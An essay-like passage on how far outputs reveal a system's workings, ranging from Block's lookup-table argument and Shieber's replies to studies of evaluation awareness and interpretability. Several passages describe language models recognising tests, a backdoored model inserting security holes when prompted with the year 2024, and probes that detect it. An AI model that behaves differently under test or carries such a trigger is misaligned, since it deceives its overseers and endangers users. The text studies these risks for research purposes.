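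In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have produced more passing results. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

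Language models may also be able to recognise tests, since test questions often differ from what ordinary users write. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) examined 11 publicly downloadable models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. Each model read 400 items, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and had to classify each one. Their accuracy ranged from 47.5 to 77 percent, and guessing would give 50. Chance alone can easily move a score on 400 items by five points, but six of the 11 models did better than chance would explain.

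Larger models were not consistently better at recognising tests. In the Gemma family, accuracy fell from 77 percent for the smallest model to 61 percent for the middle one and 51 percent for the largest. In the Qwen family, the three largest models scored between 59 and 62 percent, and the three smallest between 47 and 56 percent. An earlier study by Chaudhary and colleagues reported that recognition of tests rises steadily with size across families, but it covered only one or two sizes in most families.

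Manek also looked for the distinction in the models' internal activity. A simple measure of that activity separated the two kinds of item with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. The highest value came from the smallest Llama model, which scored 51 percent when asked directly and gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the items. A model may therefore have more information about whether it is in a test than its answers show. The size of the gap is uncertain, because AUC and accuracy are different scales. Manek also reported the AUC for the layer of each network that separated these same items best, which makes the internal signal look somewhat stronger than it is.

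These results concern whether models can tell a test from ordinary use, but don't show that any of the models behaved differently in the two situations. The largest model had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the results may not carry over to the most capable systems. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), whose earlier work Manek cites, found a similar internal signal in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

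Making tests more realistic should reduce the problem, but a tester who can't see inside the system can't be sure when they are realistic enough. Records of ordinary use avoid this difficulty. If *m* randomly chosen uses include no failures, the limit of 3/*m* applies to the failure rate in ordinary use, as long as people keep using the system in the same way. The drawback for a system with dangerous failures is that the first one recorded will have happened to a user.

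## A lookup table that answers like a person

Suppose the tester of the sealed machine had unlimited time, tried every possible input and wrote down every output. The tester could then predict the machine perfectly without knowing what was inside. Philosophers have argued about whether there would be anything left to understand, mainly in connection with intelligence. Their central example is a machine that contains little more than a list of inputs and outputs.

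### Block's argument

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some people have since treated the ability to pass as sufficient for intelligence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that it isn't. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

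1. A machine that looks up its replies in a table could respond sensibly to anything a judge might type during a test of fixed length.
2. That machine would not be intelligent.
3. Therefore, a system's outputs don't settle whether it is intelligent, even if we include the outputs it would have given to other inputs.

The table has an entry for every sequence of remarks the judge could have typed so far. Suppose the judge opens with "Do you like gardening?" The programmers anticipated this remark and stored the reply "Only when somebody else digs." If the judge then types "Who digs for you?", the machine looks up the two remarks together and finds "My nephew, when he needs money." The same question after a different opening has its own entry, so the conversation stays coherent. Block suggested that the programmers could write the replies his Aunt Bertha might give.

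The table is enormous even if the judge has only 10,000 remarks to choose from. It needs 10,000 entries for the first turn, 10,000² for the second, and 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, for the twentieth, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block considered a more realistic case, an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences, each drawn from 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the judge types half of the sentences and the table stores only one reply to each thing the judge could say, it needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

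### Could a table pass for a person?

Apart from the table's size, the main difficulty for the first premise is that the table has no entries beyond the last turn the programmers planned for. Block replied that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for 500 years, and that the programmers could make a table that covers a conversation as long as a human life. To handle questions about this morning's news, they could write the machine's answers as those of someone who has spent 25 years alone on an island.

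McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, pointed out that the table must store a delay for each character as well as the words. Most people need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so judges could identify a machine that answered both at the same speed. The judges also must not compare their conversations, because two judges who typed the same remarks would get identical replies. These requirements make the table harder to build, but not impossible in principle.

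Block admitted that the machine he described replies sensibly, which is slightly less than replying exactly as some real person would. He thought this made no difference, because the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out what she would say.

### Is the table unintelligent?

Block wrote that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it types. He compared it to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second on one board and first on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Anyone who watched only one board would take him for a genius, and would be right to predict strong moves. But if one grandmaster stopped playing, Jones would have no moves to copy.

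Block thought an intelligent system could work differently from people. He imagined Martians who behave like us but whose minds work very differently, and thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He considered the lookup table unintelligent because looking up an entry is too simple a process, not just because the replies came from someone else. A table that came into existence by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. He could not say how rich a process intelligence requires.

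McDermott thinks this premise is much less secure than it looks. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing a calculation with stored results. For example, a program that squares the numbers from 1 to 10 can become a list of ten squares. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic process could in principle convert it into Block's table, and nobody would have to think of any replies. McDermott argues that if we would call the original model intelligent, we can't rule out that the converted version is too.

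This is a good reply to the claim that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers, but I don't think it refutes the premise. The conversion guarantees the same outputs, but whether it also preserves intelligence is the point in dispute. Someone had to multiply to produce the list of squares, but a person who reads 49 off the list is not multiplying. Similarly, one can hold that the model of the mind did the thinking during the conversion and that the table does not think when it answers.

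### What behaviour shows if no such table can exist

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepted that Block's machine is conceivable, but argued that a judge can rule it out in practice. His argument starts by extending the results of tested conversations to untested ones. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible series of remarks, and the judge tries *k* of them at random. Then

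chance of sensible responses to more than three-quarters of them < e^(−*k*/16)

where e is about 2.718. The chance is less than about 1 in 500 after 100 tests, and less than about 1 in 10²⁷ after 1,000. Rare failures that the tests miss don't affect this reasoning, because it only has to show that the machine can handle a large share of possible conversations.

Shieber then asked how much storage a machine would need to memorise that large a share. He estimated, very generously, that the part of the universe that could affect a given place can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. Written English carries about one bit per character, so each character roughly doubles the number of conversations the machine must cover. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more conversations than that part of the universe could store. People can say that much in less than a minute. Even if the capacity were 10¹⁰⁰⁰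 times as large, 800 words would be enough to exceed it.

The table with 10⁸⁰ entries is below Shieber's limit only because its judge has so few remarks to choose from. If the judge could type anything, there would be 10⁸⁰ possibilities after about 53 words, based on Shieber's estimate of the information in English.

A very large memory is also slow, because no signal travels faster than light. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for this delay, which reduces the longest test a memorising machine could pass to about 27 seconds, or 18 with a stricter physical limit on storage. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre could pass only tests shorter than six seconds.

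These calculations assume that the designers can't predict the judge's questions. If they knew what the judge liked to ask, they could store far fewer replies. Shieber noted that reading a transcript therefore proves less than asking the questions oneself, since the reader has to trust that the judge didn't keep to topics the machine was ready for.

Block had already considered the objection that his table is too big to exist. He answered that it only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent just meant being able to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, whatever the laws of physics allowed. He also suggested that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so the table could fit inside a head. Shieber replied that, according to current physics, a region of space can hold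 only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an amendment under which a system counts as intelligent if it can reply sensibly without needing resources that grow explosively with the length of the conversation. Block welcomed this as a concession, because the extra condition is about what happens inside the system. He also thought it might exclude too much, since human thinking may only postpone such growth.

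I think Block is right about the definition and Shieber is right about the evidence. Someone who knows a limit on a system's size can learn something about its insides from its behaviour, just as the tester of the sealed machine could in principle rule out a secret code by knowing how many states the machine had. But the size limit rules out only pure memorisation. Many compact mechanisms remain possible, including Block's hybrid of a modest table and tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by turning a user's words into questions. Shieber did not claim to have shown that a machine that passes the test is intelligent.

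### If attributing beliefs predicts well

Dennett also gave a more general answer to what is left to understand. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the state of the system's parts. From the design stance, the observer assumes the system works as its maker intended, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as having beliefs and goals, and works out what would be rational for it to do. Someone playing a chess computer can't calculate the movements of its electrons and probably hasn't read its program, but can safely expect it to take an undefended queen.

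For Dennett, having beliefs means being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great variety. In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, he asked whether such beliefs are real or just convenient fictions. He counted a pattern as real if describing the data by the pattern, and then adding the exceptions, is shorter than listing all the data. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular stripes with nine dots wrong, one can describe the stripes in a few words and then name the nine exceptions at ten bits each. This takes far fewer than 900 bits, so the stripes are real despite the errors.

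By this test, Block's table also contains a real pattern. Someone who mistook the table for Aunt Bertha could predict a great many of its replies from a page about her tastes, memories and opinions, which would be far shorter than a list of 10⁸⁰ entries. But they would have to know about the table to predict that the replies stop after the twentieth turn.

Dennett also accepted that two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same person and predict equally well, though their predictions would fail in different cases. He did not think there had to be a further fact that made one of them right. Many philosophers find this hard to accept because they think what a person believes is a fact about the person, and successful predictions are only evidence of it.

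### Plus or quus

A similar dispute arises about rules. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, published in 1982, Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person has always used the word "plus" for a different function, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

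All the person's earlier answers fit both functions. If "plus" meant quus, the correct answer is now 5.

So far this resembles the formulas that continue 2, 4, 6 with 8 or 14, but Kripke's sceptic goes further by granting the observer complete knowledge of the person's behaviour and mind. If the person learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it gives a different result for large heaps. The person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle which rule they were following either, because people are also disposed to make certain mistakes, so what someone would answer is not always what the rule requires. The solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein stops looking for a fact about the individual that settles this. Instead, we say that someone is adding when their answers agree with those of a community that can correct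 them.

An observer can find out what a calculator will output for 68 + 57 by trying it or by examining the wiring, but it is harder to tell which outputs are errors. Suppose a small circuit can store only the whole numbers from 0 to 255, and starts again from 0 when a sum is larger. For 200 + 100 it gives 44, because 300 − 256 = 44. We could say that the circuit adds and has made a mistake, or that it correctly follows a rule of adding and then subtracting 256 when the sum exceeds 255. Both descriptions fit its outputs and its wiring, so an engineer would have to ask what the circuit was for to choose between them.

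This makes no difference to someone predicting the exact output, since the answer is 44 either way. But someone predicting whether the output will be right has to know which rule the circuit should follow.

### Prediction, alteration and mechanism

"Understanding a system" can mean at least three things. An observer may be able to predict its outputs under current conditions, predict what would happen if someone altered the system or its circumstances, or explain how it works. People often assume that an observer who can do one of these can also do the next.

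Suppose the lights in an office building go out at seven every evening. A neighbour who has watched for a year can predict this almost without error. But the neighbour doesn't know whether a timer or a guard on his rounds turns them off, and so can't tell whether they will stay on if the guard falls ill. The medical system with two possible internal models presented the same difficulty.

The neighbour could find out by experiment, and with enough experiments people can learn what each alteration does without learning the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years, and had long been able to predict its effect on a fever, before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of substances called prostaglandins.

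Knowing how a system works doesn't guarantee that you can predict what it will do. Block's machine finds the entry for everything the judge has typed and prints the stored reply. Someone who knows only this can't predict a single reply, whereas a niece who thinks she is typing to her aunt may predict dozens. But if somebody deletes a random tenth of the entries, the person who knows about the table can predict the effect better. The niece might expect her aunt to become forgetful about particular people or recent events. The person who knows about the table can work out that the machine will reply normally until it reaches a missing entry, and that it will complete a 20-turn conversation only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰).

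Engineers are in a similar position with neural networks. They can read every number in a network and follow every step of the arithmetic, but they usually have to run it to find out what it will do. For a more useful understanding, they need a description that is much shorter than the list of numbers and still predicts what happens when something changes.

### Looking inside AI models

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find such descriptions by studying and altering a network's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, argues that behavioural tests are not enough to establish that a model is safe. Models may have seen the test questions in training, or score so high on a test that it no longer reveals their weaknesses. Two models may give the same answers although one relies on a shortcut that will fail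 elsewhere. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Outputs also don't show engineers which part of the network to change if they want to remove one dangerous ability and keep the rest.

For someone who wants to predict a model, the shortcut and the recognised test are more serious than the other problems, because they are cases of underdetermination, where the same outputs fit more than one explanation. Fresh and harder questions can fix the first problem, and the last is about control rather than prediction.

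Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built a trigger into a language model. The model wrote safe code when the prompt set the conversation in 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would have seen no sign of it. In later work, researchers trained simple probes on the internal activity of such models, which predicted when the bad behaviour would appear with an AUC above 0.99.

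This is good evidence that a network's internal activity can contain a warning that is missing from its ordinary outputs. But the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they could check the probes against known answers. Nobody knows whether an ordinary model has a trigger to find.

Barez and colleagues also claim that behavioural tests can only confirm that a model has an ability, and that showing it lacks one requires looking inside. I doubt that current methods can show this because, as their review notes, an analysis may correctly identify one computation behind a behaviour and miss others that also produce it. So failing to find a dangerous ability inside a network, much like failing to trigger it from outside, doesn't show that the ability is absent. The methods are also expensive and hard to apply to behaviour that unfolds over a long text, and an alteration that works on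 one model may not work on another. The review calls the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

Researchers also have reason to study models through their behaviour, much as psychologists study people without examining their brains. An investigator can choose a narrow question with a measurable answer, such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name that appeared 100 words earlier than one that appeared 50 words earlier. Guessing the answer before measuring it tests the investigator's understanding of the model. People who become skilled at this may find inputs that lead a model to misbehave, which its developers can then use in training. They can also study models whose owners don't let outsiders see the internals.

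One objection is that companies replace their models so often that knowledge of any one soon goes out of date. Some of that knowledge probably carries over, since in *Strangers to Themselves* the behaviour of other models was often the best guide to a new one. A harder objection to answer is that a model may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently in ordinary use, as the Volkswagen cars did with emissions tests.

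Looking inside a system has so far given people only small and unreliable gains in prediction. In the experiments described earlier, saliency maps helped slightly in one case and did harm in another, and the similar pictures in the baseball task raised scores only a little. However, saliency maps are a poor test of mechanistic methods because they show which parts of an input matter but not what the network does with them. Some versions are also insensitive to the network's own parameters, as Barez and colleagues note, so they can't tell an observer much about the particular network.

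Programs that read internal activity, called probes, have done better, at least on narrow questions for which researchers had plenty of labelled examples. But a probe also learns from a record, in this case of internal activity paired with known outcomes. It can predict almost perfectly without showing how the network produces the behaviour, and it can fail when conditions change.
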